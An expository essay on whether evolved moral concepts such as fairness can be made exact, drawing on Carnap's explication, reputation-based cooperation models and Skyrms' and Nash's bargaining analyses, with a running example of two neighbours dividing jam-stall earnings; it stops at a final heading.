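# Whether evolved and culturally transmitted moral concepts can be formalised

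## What would it mean to formalise a moral concept?

Moral concepts are the concepts people use to judge conduct and character, such as fair, cruel, owed or blameworthy. To formalise one is to state it so exactly that rules determine whether and how it applies to a described situation. Many biologists, psychologists and philosophers think people acquired these concepts through genetic and cultural evolution, because using them to judge one another helped people benefit from cooperating. Nobody designed the concepts, and people use them loosely. Economists, logicians, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to make them exact, often with different aims.

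### A dispute over shared earnings

Two neighbours, Ana and Ben, make jam at home and sell it from one market stall. Ana works eight hours. Ben works four, but his flat came with a much better stove, so his jars bring in $160 and hers $80. The stall costs $30 to rent, which leaves $210 to divide. Ben proposes that each keep what their own jars earned, less half the rent, which gives Ana $65 and him $145. Ana answers that she worked twice as long and that the stove was luck, so they should divide the money by hours worked, with $140 for her and $70 for him. A friend suggests $105 each.

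All three proposals have supporters. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, sort people by the inequalities they accept. Egalitarians accept none, meritocrats accept those that reflect performance but not those that reflect luck, and libertarians accept both if the procedure was fair. An earlier experiment by Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, resembled the jam case. Each student chose how much to invest, the experimenters fixed the rate of return, and the students then proposed how to divide what a pair had jointly produced. Each proposal had an even chance of taking effect. A substantial fraction of the students held each of the three views.

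People with no money at stake disagree too. Almås and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public in the United States and Norway decided what two online workers should receive. One worker had $6 and the other nothing, either because of a lottery or because the first had produced more. In both countries, people accepted more inequality when it came from performance. The share of meritocrats was very similar in both, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. *Fairness Across the World* (2026), which covers more than 65,000 participants in 60 countries, traces most of the variation between countries to whether people think inequality caused by luck is fair. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on that study, most people in China and India opposed redistributing what someone had gained by chance, so they would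 presumably let Ben keep the benefit of his stove.

### Cooperation, games and norms

If Ana and Ben had each run a stall, she would have cleared $50 and he $130, for a total of $180. Together they cleared $210. The extra $30 is the cooperation surplus, the amount the parties gain by acting together instead of separately, and it gives them something to argue about. Of the three proposals, only Ben's leaves both of them better off than they would have been alone. They could also disagree about whether this counts morally in favour of his proposal or only shows that he has the stronger bargaining position.

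People often fail to collect a surplus at all. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose you and another person can each help the other, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The table shows the payoffs, yours first.

| | The other helps | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
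| You help | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| You do not help | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

You are better off by 1 if you do not help, whatever the other person does. The same is true for them, so two people who each consider only their own payoff get nothing, although both could have had 2 by helping. Mutual refusal, unlike mutual help, is an equilibrium, which means that no one gains by changing their behaviour alone.

A coordination game poses a milder problem. If Ana and Ben each get 2 by going to the market on the same day and 0 otherwise, then both going on Saturday is an equilibrium, and so is both going on Sunday. Neither is tempted to cheat, so they only need to settle on a day. Dividing the jam money combines features of both games. Any split that gives Ana between $50 and $80 leaves both at least as well off as separate stalls would, so they share an interest in agreeing, but each extra dollar for one is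 a dollar less for the other.

A norm is a shared standard of conduct whose breach others disapprove of or punish, and it can change what people have reason to do. Suppose that anyone who refuses to help loses goodwill worth 2. Refusing a helper now brings 3 − 2 = 1, while helping one brings 2. Refusing someone who refuses brings −2, while helping them brings −1. Helping is now the better choice in both columns, as it would be with any penalty above 1. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, describes norms of fairness, reciprocity and promise-keeping as "transforming" games like the prisoner's dilemma. A norm is more than a habit, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts an anthropologist's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share. Hardly anyone was sharing, yet the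 norm still explained why they hunted alone. The same entry warns against explaining a norm by its usefulness, since many norms persist despite being harmful or inefficient.

Two processes could have produced such standards. In genetic evolution, inherited variants become more or less common over generations, for instance because their bearers leave more or fewer offspring. In cultural evolution, socially learned beliefs, norms and skills change over time because people copy some more than others or because some survive better. The two processes can interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* suggests, for example, that an inherited tendency to favour relatives may have helped shape "family first" norms. It leaves open whether natural selection favoured the capacity for moral judgment as such or whether that capacity is a by-product of general intelligence.

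### How a moral concept can be inexact

People who call fairness "vague" may mean any of several things, and what would count as making it exact depends on which they mean.

A concept is vague in the strict sense if it has borderline cases, where nothing settles whether it applies. If Ana had worked five minutes longer than Ben, most people who care about hours would consider an equal split plainly fair. Many of them would object if she had worked twice as long, but no particular minute marks the change. An exact version of the concept has to draw a line somewhere or replace yes-or-no with degrees.

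A concept has open texture if an unforeseen case could leave its application unsettled, however clear it has been so far. "Hours worked" is clear until Ben buys a machine that stirs the pot while he sleeps, and then it is unclear whether those hours count. The everyday concept of a planet had the same problem. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder 2018) recounts how astronomers found many icy and rocky bodies similar to Pluto, including Eris, which is more massive than Pluto, and the concept did not settle whether Eris was a tenth planet. Pinder rightly calls Eris a borderline case, but the borderline appeared only when Eris was discovered, so a definition that removes every borderline case its author thinks of can still have open texture.

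A formal rule can allow for a moral concept's dependence on context by taking the context as one of its inputs. When experimenters give people money that nobody has earned, all the fairness views that Almås and colleagues discuss recommend equal shares. The views differ only when work or choice is involved. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe norms in general as group-specific and context-dependent solutions to strategic problems. The hard part is listing the relevant features of the context, which may be numerous.

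More precision does not help much with disputes over content. Ana, Ben and their friend have each stated a rule from which the division follows by arithmetic. They understand one another perfectly and still disagree. Sharper wording can even bring out new disagreements. "Performance" might mean hours, which favours Ana, or output, which favours Ben. Suppose Ben's output had come from a talent for making jam rather than from a stove. Anyone who writes "luck" into a rule would have to decide whether it includes talent. NHH's *The talent paradox* (2026) reports that Americans accept inequality due to talent more readily than inequality due to luck, even after adjusting for beliefs about how much people control either.

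### What "formalise" can mean

Researchers who say they have formalised a piece of morality have built quite different things. Some model how a norm arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how repeated games are used as a simple approximation of life in a close-knit group, where people meet again and learn from each other's behaviour. Such a model might show why neighbours who deal with each other every week come to share, but it wouldn't settle what is right in the case of the $210.

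A system of rules in logic is meant to produce verdicts. It states principles and facts in a formal language, and conclusions about what someone must or may do follow by proof. Defining a single concept exactly is a smaller task. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, gives the example of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's definition of blameworthiness, on which a person is blameworthy when an action shows an attitude toward others that impairs the relations they can have with that person. This definition is more exact than the ordinary concept, but it is not fully formal, because it uses no symbols and leaves "impairs" to judgment.

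Psychologists and economists more often want a model that predicts people's judgments. Cappelen and colleagues, for example, estimated what share of the students divided money as an egalitarian, a meritocrat or a libertarian would. A classifier trained on examples can also predict judgments, without anyone first stating a principle. Awad, Levine and colleagues describe such work on kidney allocation in *Computational ethics*, which proposes putting both moral theories and human moral judgment into algorithmic form. Researchers ask people which features of patients matter, have them choose between pairs of patients, and train a system to learn the weight people give to each feature.

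Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that the others can be done. A classifier might reproduce every verdict in its data even if nobody can say what definition, if any, it has learned. A sound model of why sharing spread would be compatible with any of the three ways of dividing the jam money.

### Carnap's tests and Strawson's objection

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of what makes an exact definition good. He defined explication as replacing an inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* quotes his statement of this procedure from his 1950 book on probability. Explication begins informally, with examples and counterexamples that show which use of the word is meant. Someone explicating "fair" would first say whether they mean fair shares, fair procedures or fair criticism.

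Carnap then set four tests, each a matter of degree:

- **Similarity.** One can use the new concept in most cases where people used the old one. Differences are permitted. Biologists' concept of a fish excludes whales, which the everyday concept once covered.
- **Exactness.** Explicit rules govern its use, and they tie it to a system of other well-understood concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** It figures in many general statements. "Warm" appears in few laws of physics, while temperature appears in the law relating the pressure and volume of a gas.
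- **Simplicity.** The definition, and the laws that use it, are as simple as the other tests allow.

Because the starting concept is inexact, it has no single correct explicatum, or more exact replacement. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, adds that one concept can have several explicata at once, for different purposes. "Fair" could have one explicatum for wages and another for windfalls.

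The rule "divide in proportion to hours" is very exact and simple. It matches the ordinary concept of fairness tolerably well in a workplace but badly in a family. Fruitfulness is harder to judge for a moral concept, because ethics has no agreed body of laws in which the concept could figure. One definition of fairness might support elegant theorems about bargaining while another better predicts which offers people refuse, and Carnap's tests provide no way to rank these two kinds of fruitfulness.

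P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does not solve the typical philosophical problem. He wrote that its effect is "to change the subject", and compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. He thought scientific concepts could not take over some uses of language, including pleading in court and appraising people's characters and actions, so his objection applies directly to moral concepts.

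As Pinder explains, Strawson thought that a philosophical problem typically arises when reasoning that seems sound leads to a conclusion that seems unacceptable. For example, a plate feels warm to one person and cold to another, and neither seems mistaken, so it seems the plate cannot really be either. Replacing warmth with temperature blocks the argument, because a thermometer reading need not match anyone's sensations. But it does not explain why the original reasoning was tempting. If the new concept instead stays very close to the old one, Strawson thought, the problem is solved mainly by explaining how the two are related, and the exact concept helps only a little.

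Carnap replied that natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes, and that nobody faults a bacteriologist for cutting samples with a microtome instead. The analogy only partly works, because the philosopher's question was about the ordinary concept. As Patrick Maher, himself a defender of explication, noted, the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives. Maher's own defence is better. If the exact concept has matched the ordinary one well elsewhere, a result proved about the exact concept is some reason to expect the same of the ordinary one. One can then restate the proof in ordinary terms and check whether it is still convincing.

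How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. Astronomers wanted a workable classification and lost nothing by redefining "planet". Ana and Ben could likewise do well to write next season's contract in terms of hours. But if Ana asks whether Ben treated her fairly this season, a formula can settle the question only if there is a further argument that it measures what she asked about. Strawson's objection doesn't rule out such an argument, but it does mean that the formula's exactness alone can't supply one.

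### Describing judgments and getting them right

Descriptive claims are about how people judge, and normative claims are about what is right. A formal model can succeed at one and fail at the other. Suppose a model forecast exactly how a thousand strangers would divide the $210. Ana could accept the forecast and still think most of the strangers were wrong. A correct principle of fairness, if there is one, might also be a poor predictor of what people say.

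Public opinion and expert judgement have already conflicted in policy on self-driving cars. A German commission set up in 2016 considered what the cars should do when saving one person means sacrificing another, and it prohibited any use of the victims' ages. Awad and colleagues report that surveys found the public typically willing to spare the young over the old. Software that matched public opinion would therefore break the commission's rule. This conflict doesn't settle who is right, since an expert body can be mistaken as well.

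Evolutionary explanations of morality are primarily descriptive: they concern why people make the judgments they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no simple way to get from them to conclusions about what is justified.

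## How can selection and cultural transmission turn gains from cooperation into moral norms?

People who accept help without giving any gain the benefit without the loss. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a helper loses 1 and the other person gains 3. Suppose half of a large population always helps, the other half never does, and people meet at random. Everyone receives help in half of their encounters, for an average gain of 1.5 per encounter, but helpers also lose 1 each time. This leaves helpers with 0.5 and free-riders with 1.5. If people who gain more have more children, or if others copy them more often, refusal spreads until nobody helps and everyone gets 0.

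Helping can survive only if its benefits go mainly to those who help. Biologists have found several processes that have this effect, each only under certain conditions. Below, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. In the example, b = 3 and c = 1.

### Relatives and repeated partners

Close relatives often carry the same inherited variants. Under a rule the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, a variant that makes its bearers help relatives can spread if rb > c, where r is relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative has the same variant through common descent. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Helping a sibling in the example is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, more than the cost of 1, but helping a cousin is worth only 0.375. This process, kin selection, accounts well for parental care. *Prismal view of ethics* (Isufi, Poje and colleagues,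 2022) calls its range limited, and most moral norms also cover people who are not close relatives.

Direct reciprocity is help in return for help from the same person. Suppose two partners both play tit for tat, which means they help at first and then do whatever the other did last time. After each round they meet again with probability w, so they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average and gain b − c in each. Someone who always refuses to help a tit-for-tat partner gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit for tat does better if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b. In the example, the partners need more than a one-in-three chance of meeting again.

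Reciprocity works for pairs because refusing to cooperate in return hurts only the person who refused first. If ten households maintain a well and one stops, a neighbour who stops in response also harms the other eight. Isufi and colleagues report that reciprocity tends to collapse in larger groups.

### Reputation and the rules for assigning it

Under indirect reciprocity, people who help others receive help from third parties who have seen or heard about it, so two people who meet only once can still have reason to cooperate. In a simple version of the theory, the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation must exceed c/b, which is again one third in the example.

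Knowing what someone did is not enough, however, because observers also need a rule for judging it. In the standard models a donor either helps or refuses a recipient, and observers then label the donor good or bad. Donors generally help people they regard as good and refuse people they regard as bad. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, set out four well-known rules for assigning this standing:

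| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under Image Scoring, observers consider only whether the donor helped. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives a condition that shows the problem with this rule. Helping benefits the donor if the increase in their chance of being labelled good, multiplied by the value of a good reputation, exceeds the cost c. For the rules in the table, that value is exactly b when everyone agrees about reputations. If observers make mistakes 2% of the time, helping a good person raises the chance of a good label from 0.02 to 0.98.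 That increase is worth 0.96 × 3 = 2.88, well above the cost of 1.

Under Image Scoring, helping a bad person brings the same 2.88, so donors who refuse bad people, as they are supposed to, do worse than donors who help everyone. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) describe how unconditional helpers replace these discriminating donors, and free-riders then replace the unconditional helpers once they are common. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) explain in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* how one accidental failure to help can also do damage by spreading. The donor gets a bad name, the next person refuses to help them and gets a bad name too, and so on.

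Simple Standing and Stern Judging avoid this because observers also consider whom the donor refused. Under Simple Standing, refusing a bad person saves the donor 1 and leaves their reputation intact. Stern Judging gives donors a stronger reason to refuse, because helping a bad person would make them bad. Shunning also gives donors a reason to refuse, but any donor who meets a bad person becomes bad whether or not they help, so bad reputations keep spreading.

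Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa studied a larger set of rules, in which the donor's own previous reputation also matters. These rules must judge eight situations (a good or bad donor, a good or bad recipient, help or refusal), so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign reputations. Donors can act on the two reputations in 2⁴ = 16 ways, which gives 4,096 combinations. According to *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, only eight of these sustained cooperation and resisted every rare alternative.

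As Glynatsi and colleagues explain, these "leading eight" norms share four principles. Good people help each other and keep their good reputation by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person can refuse to help a bad one without losing their good reputation. A bad person can regain a good reputation by helping a good person. These principles leave open how to judge a good person who helps a bad one, a bad person who helps another bad person, and a bad person who refuses to help another bad person. Each of these three cases can be judged good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 norms.

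Each of these norms contains a small formal moral concept, since a rule determines the verdict from the reputations and the act. The principles resemble ordinary ideas of blame, justified punishment and forgiveness. But more than one such concept can keep cooperation stable. Helping a bad person is wrong under Stern Judging and permissible under Simple Standing, and both rules sustain cooperation if everyone agrees about who is bad.

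Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people judge in this way. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors from 0 to 100. Donors who refused someone with a record of giving got worse ratings than donors who refused someone without one, so participants considered whom a donor had refused. The same paper reviews earlier work with mixed results. In one experiment, showing donors whom a person had refused made no difference to how often they helped that person. In another, people who used only the donor's own record were about twice as common as people who also considered the recipient's. Participants in a third study rated refusing a bad person as neutral, whereas under the leading eight a good donor who does so stays good.

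### When observers disagree

Most of these results assume that everyone agrees about everyone's reputation. Suppose Carla wrongly believes Dev is bad and refuses to help him. Observers who think well of Dev will think badly of Carla, while those who share her mistake will think she acted properly. They will then disagree about the next person who decides whether to help Carla. This is especially damaging under Stern Judging, because a donor who acts on her own opinion looks good to an observer only if the two agree about the recipient.

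Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated populations of 50 in which players misperceived 5% of actions and help gave the recipient five times what the donor lost. Each leading-eight norm competed with always helping and never helping. Four of them, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging, were in use less than 1% of the time. Only Consistent Standing did well, and it was in use 89% of the time. It differs from Stern Judging in requiring a bad donor to help a bad recipient. Even where it was common, players rarely cooperated more than about 65% of the time.

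Murase and Hilbe later proved more generally that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if people's opinions of others are statistically independent. Carla then can't infer from her own opinion of Dev what an observer thinks of him, so she gains nothing by using her opinion to decide whether to help him. She does best either to help everyone or to help no one, depending on what a good reputation is worth.

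Partial agreement about reputations can be enough to keep a norm stable, but this depends on the norm and on the benefit of help, b, relative to its cost, c. Under Simple Standing, when everyone sees every action and errors are rare, if Carla thinks Dev is bad, another observer is about equally likely to think him good or bad. Refusing to help him saves Carla c but gives her an even chance of losing a good reputation, which is worth b. She therefore gains by refusing only if b/2 < c, which is false when b = 3 and c = 1. Murase and Hilbe find that Simple Standing is stable in this setting only when b/c is between about 1 and 2, so making help more valuable can undermine it. Stern Judging is unstable in the same setting whatever the benefit.

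Gossip can bring opinions closer together. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) models gossip explicitly, and Murase and Hilbe show that enough of it stabilises Stern Judging. With b = 3, c = 1 and 2% errors, their formulas imply that Stern Judging is stable only if, when one person thinks well of someone, a second person is at least about 67% likely to do so too. Public institutions that broadcast reputations, which *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* studies, can produce agreement more directly.

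Michel-Mata and colleagues recently proposed a rule that sustains cooperation without gossip or institutions. Under this rule, "look twice, forgive once", observers watch two of a person's actions and call the person good if at least one was good. With a 2% error rate, and when recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, the rule led to cooperation in over 99.8% of interactions under both Image Scoring and Stern Judging. Under Stern Judging, though, the rule could not spread from a few users in a population where nobody helped.

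Kobe University (2026) describes a model by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues in which observers also update their opinion of the recipient, who looks good after receiving help and bad after being refused it. People who watch the same interaction therefore agree more about the recipient. The researchers tested over a million combinations of norms and found 61 that were both stable and highly cooperative, all of which involved judging the recipient in some way. It is still unknown whether people really form reputations this way. Such a rule can be very good at sustaining cooperation, but it is unfair because it lowers people's standing for something that others did to them. Tham warns that the tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying.

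### Choosing partners

People can also respond to a bad partner by finding another. In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) trace fairness to this kind of choice in mutually beneficial cooperation. Suppose a worker's partner gives her $50 of each day's earnings when others would give her $70. She should leave if the gain from switching exceeds its cost, which here means that finding and joining a new partner costs less than $20 for each day she expects to stay with the new partner.

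When people can choose their partners, greedy people lose partners, while people who give more than necessary keep theirs but earn less. Partner choice therefore affects how people share as well as whether they help. It does little for a worker who has no alternative partners. Predicting how people will divide the gains when alternatives are plentiful also requires a theory of bargaining.

### Copying, punishment and competition between groups

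None of the arguments about reputation requires genes for particular norms. The simulations by Hilbe and colleagues use a simple form of cultural evolution, in which players occasionally compare themselves with someone else and tend to copy those with higher payoffs.

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson have developed the cultural side of the theory furthest. They emphasise that people also copy the majority, and are more likely to adopt its practice than its share of the group would predict. Suppose each learner looks at three people at random and does what most of them do. A practice followed by 60% of the group will rise to about 65% after one round of learning and 72% after two, while one followed by 40% will fall to about 35% after one round. Such copying preserves whatever is already common, whether or not it is useful, so it can keep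 neighbouring groups different.

Punishment can have a similar effect. Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper is titled "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups". The penalty of 2 that made helping the better choice for each player in the prisoner's dilemma would also make obeying the better choice under a rule that everyone must burn food worth 1 each month, although such a rule benefits nobody.

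But punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so people who obey the rule and leave punishment to others do slightly better than those who punish. One solution is to punish those who don't punish. In 2001, Henrich and Boyd proposed another, in which even a weak tendency to copy the majority can outweigh this disadvantage when offences are rare. If punishing an offender lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.2 and only 2% of people offend, someone who punishes each offender once loses just 0.004 per group member. Withholding help avoids the problem, because someone who refuses to help a person in bad standing keeps what they would have given up by helping. Under Stern Judging, bystanders also have a reason to refuse, because those who help the offender lose their own standing.

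If punishment can stabilise nearly any norm, something else has to explain why so many norms are useful, and competition between groups is one candidate. Charles Darwin thought in 1871 that a higher standard of morality would give "an immense advantage to one tribe over another", even if it gave individuals little or no advantage. Hodgson (2013), in *The Evolution of Morality and the End of Economic Man*, notes that Darwin did not answer the objection that selfish members would free-ride within a virtuous tribe and eventually outbreed the others.

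The cultural version of Darwin's idea deals better with free-riding. If each group punishes departures from its own norm, free-riding doesn't pay within any of them. Groups with more useful norms can then grow faster, win wars, attract migrants or have their customs copied. Cultural differences between groups may also be larger than genetic ones, because newcomers and their children often adopt local customs. In 2009, Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries and found that, on average, about 8% of the variation in answers to a survey of values lay between the countries, compared with about 0.5% of the genetic variation. Those figures imply that, for a trait that puts individuals at a disadvantage within their group to spread, its advantage to the group must be about 12 times that disadvantage if the trait is cultural, and nearly 200 times if it is genetic.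 But modern countries are only a rough stand-in for the groups in which moral norms first developed.

Researchers disagree about how much of human cooperation can be explained by competition between groups. Richerson and colleagues argued in 2016 that it is an essential part of the explanation. The psychologist Steven Pinker had objected in 2012 that groups do not copy themselves as genes do, and that individual advantages, such as a good reputation, account for much of what group selection was supposed to explain. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated from records of group extinctions in New Guinea that a beneficial norm would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through competition between groups. That would be fast enough to matter over human prehistory, but too slow to explain many historical changes in morality. Even without such competition, reputation and partner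 choice can explain why people follow a cooperative norm once it exists. The case for group competition seems strongest as an explanation of why some stable norms, out of many possible ones, became widespread.

### What the models leave out

Together these models show that norms of helping, punishing and forgiving can persist among individuals who respond only to payoffs. They also give some reason to think that such norms can arise where nobody cooperates, although this is harder. Hilbe and colleagues found that several leading-eight norms almost never recovered once everyone had become a free-rider. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), however, simulated agents that start by always refusing to cooperate can learn any of the leading eight. When reputations are almost always observable, these strategies are stable if the weight agents put on the future exceeds c/b, the same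 threshold as for tit for tat.

Showing that a process could have produced moral norms does not show that it did. The models are also very simple. Most have two actions, two reputations and no dispute about what counts as helping, so they leave out much of what makes ordinary moral concepts hard to formalise.

Hodgson objects that models of cooperation leave out morality itself. He argues that people experience moral judgments as inescapable, and as more than preferences or conventions. He writes that most people refrain from murder because they believe it is wrong, and would still refrain in a country where it went unpunished. By contrast, a player in a reputation model helps only because it benefits from helping, or because it copied someone who benefited.

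Baumard and colleagues distinguish the question of why morality was advantageous from the question of how minds produce moral judgments. The models address only the first. Natural selection or cultural learning could have met the need for reliable cooperation by giving people a conscience, since guilt might keep someone honest when calculating the odds of being caught would not. So the missing feeling of obligation doesn't refute the models' account of why norms spread. But it does mean that "good" has a much thinner meaning in these models than in ordinary speech, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" throughout wouldn't change how any player behaves.

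## Can the evolution of cooperation explain a precise notion of fairness?

The reputation models explain why people might help each other, but they don't specify how to divide the gains. Theorists have proposed exact formulas for this division, along with evolutionary arguments for them. Fairness in dividing gains is probably the best candidate for a moral concept that an evolutionary account could make precise.

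### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract*, starts with a case on which almost everyone agrees. Two people come across a cake. Neither has a special right to it, and it will spoil if they cannot agree on how to divide it. Each writes down the percentage they claim and hands it to a referee. If the claims total more than 100%, neither gets anything. Otherwise, each gets what they claimed. When the researchers Nydegger and Owen asked people to divide a dollar, all of them split it equally.

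Self-interest does not explain this result. My best claim is whatever share you leave unclaimed, so if you are going to claim two thirds, my best claim is one third. Every pair of positive claims that totals 100% is an equilibrium. Imagining that people choose a split before they know which share will be theirs doesn't help if they care only about how much cake they can expect on average. An even chance of getting 99% or 1% of the cake averages 50%, the same as equal division.

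Skyrms therefore considers a large population in which people meet at random and each person always makes the same demand. Demands that earn more than average become more common through inheritance or imitation. The simplest version allows three demands: 1/3 (modest), 1/2 (fair) and 2/3 (greedy). The table shows what the person in each row receives.

| | Meets modest | Meets fair | Meets greedy |
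|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Greedy | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If nearly everyone is fair, fair people average about 1/2, modest people get 1/3 and greedy people get almost nothing, so equal division is stable. An even mix of modest and greedy people is also stable, although it wastes a third of the cake on average. The modest always get 1/3. The greedy get 2/3 in half of their meetings and nothing in the rest, which also averages 1/3. A lone fair person would get 1/2 in half of her meetings, an average of 1/4, so she would do worse than everyone else.

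Which state a population reaches depends on where it starts. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) simulated people dividing ten dimes, starting from 100,000 randomly chosen mixes of demands. In 62,209 runs, everyone ended up demanding five. Another 27,469 runs ended with some people demanding four and others six, and the rest ended in more unequal mixes. The share of runs reaching equal division stayed between 57% and 63% when they changed how finely people could divide the money. Equal division is the most likely outcome, but it isn't likely enough to explain why nearly everyone accepts it.

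Chance experiments could in principle close the gap. If people occasionally try other demands at random, a population will eventually leave the four-six mix for equal division, and will then take much longer to leave equal division. But the move to equal division could take a very long time. In a population of 10,000, the four-six mix includes about 3,333 people who demand six. Demanding five beats demanding four only if fewer than 2,000 people demand six, so about 1,334 of them would have to try five at the same time.

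### When like meets like

The results change greatly if people tend to meet others who make the same demand. In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, Skyrms supposes that a type making up a share x of the population meets its own kind with probability x + e(1 − x). Meetings are random if e = 0, and people meet only their own kind if e = 1.

With e = 0.2, greedy people meet each other more often, and their share of a modest-greedy mix falls from 1/2 to 3/8, where both types again average 1/3. A rare fair person now meets another fair person 20% of the time and a modest one 50% of the time, and so averages 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.35. This is slightly more than 1/3, so fair demands spread. Skyrms shows that equal division then takes over from any starting mix that includes some fair people. By the same arithmetic, any e above 1/6 makes the modest-greedy mix unstable.

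D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, question the assumption that like meets like. They point out that only fair people have a reason to seek out their own kind, since modest people get 1/3 from anyone and greedy people do best by avoiding each other. When only the fair sought each other out in their simulations, again with a strength of 0.2, the modest-greedy mix became stable once more, because a rare fair person in an even mix averages at most 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.30, less than the 1/3 that modest people get. When greedy people also avoided each other, the set of starting points leading to the unequal mix grew by about 67%, and by roughly another 13% when being choosy carried a penalty.

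Skyrms replied that small changes to his model do not alter the outcome, and that several of his results hold for many ways successful behaviour might spread. This answers the worry that he relied on one special rule of imitation. His reply is less convincing on partner-seeking, because letting greedy people avoid each other is not a small change.

Alexander and Skyrms give a better reply, that people who make the same demand could meet each other simply because people deal with their neighbours. They placed 10,000 simulated people on a square grid. Each played the ten-dimes game with the eight people around them, then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. The only exceptions started with fewer than 17 people demanding five. When each person instead played with eight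 people newly drawn from the whole population every generation, the success rate fell to 68%, so the neighbourhoods explain the higher rate, not the copying rule.

Imitation at the edge of a block explains the result. Suppose a block of people who demand five borders a region of people who demand four or six. Someone just inside the block has eight neighbours who also demand five, and collects 8 × 5 = 40 dimes. Someone at the border who demands six gets nothing from her three neighbours who demand five and at best 5 × 6 = 30 from the others, while the neighbours who demand five get 35. People on her side copy the demand for five, so the block grows. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* proves a sufficient condition for equal division to take over.

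This answers part of the objection, because copying one's neighbours produces clusters without anyone seeking out their own kind. But people on the grid cannot move, so greedy people cannot go looking for modest ones. The model seems to approximate small, settled communities reasonably well, but places where people can choose their partners poorly. There, fairness would need another defence, such as the partner-choice theory of Baumard and colleagues, in which people leave a greedy partner for a more generous one. Modest people in the cake game never have that incentive, because their demand is fixed.

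### The Nash bargaining solution

Equal division is the obvious answer to the cake problem because the two people are in identical positions. A general account of fairness also has to cover people who value the goods differently or have different alternatives. Wagner adds that simple bargaining models leave out how anyone acquired or produced the resource.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a more general formula in 1950. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues illustrate it with the division of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Call them Fay and Gus, and suppose neither gets anything if they fail to agree. If Fay receives x tokens, she gains x dollars and Gus gains 2(10 − x) dollars. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of their gains, 2x(10 − x). The product is 48 when Fay gets four tokens, 50 when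 she gets five and 48 when she gets six. So each receives five tokens, worth $5 to Fay and $10 to Gus.

Maximising the total instead would give Gus all ten tokens and Fay none, because the total is x + 2(10 − x) = 20 − x, which is largest when x = 0. Fay would have no reason to agree to that.

Nash derived the rule of multiplying the gains from conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet. First, the units in which we measure a person's gains should make no difference. If we measure Gus's gains in units of $2, each token is worth one unit to each of them, and their positions become identical. Nash also required that people in identical positions gain equally and that no other option would give both of them more. Only five tokens each satisfies these conditions. To cover problems that a change of units cannot make symmetrical, he added that removing options nobody would have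 chosen should not affect the solution. He proved that the product rule is the only one that meets all four conditions.

A gain here means what someone gets beyond what they would have without an agreement. If Fay could earn $4 elsewhere, the product becomes (x − 4) × 2(10 − x), which is largest when she gets seven tokens. The formula also applies to the jam money. Ana would have made $50 alone and Ben $130. If we measure their gains in dollars, the Nash solution splits the $30 surplus equally, so she gets $65 and he gets $145, as Ben proposed. Ana's longer hours don't affect the result, and neither does the fact that Ben's advantage came from a stove.

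### Fairness as a way of choosing an equilibrium

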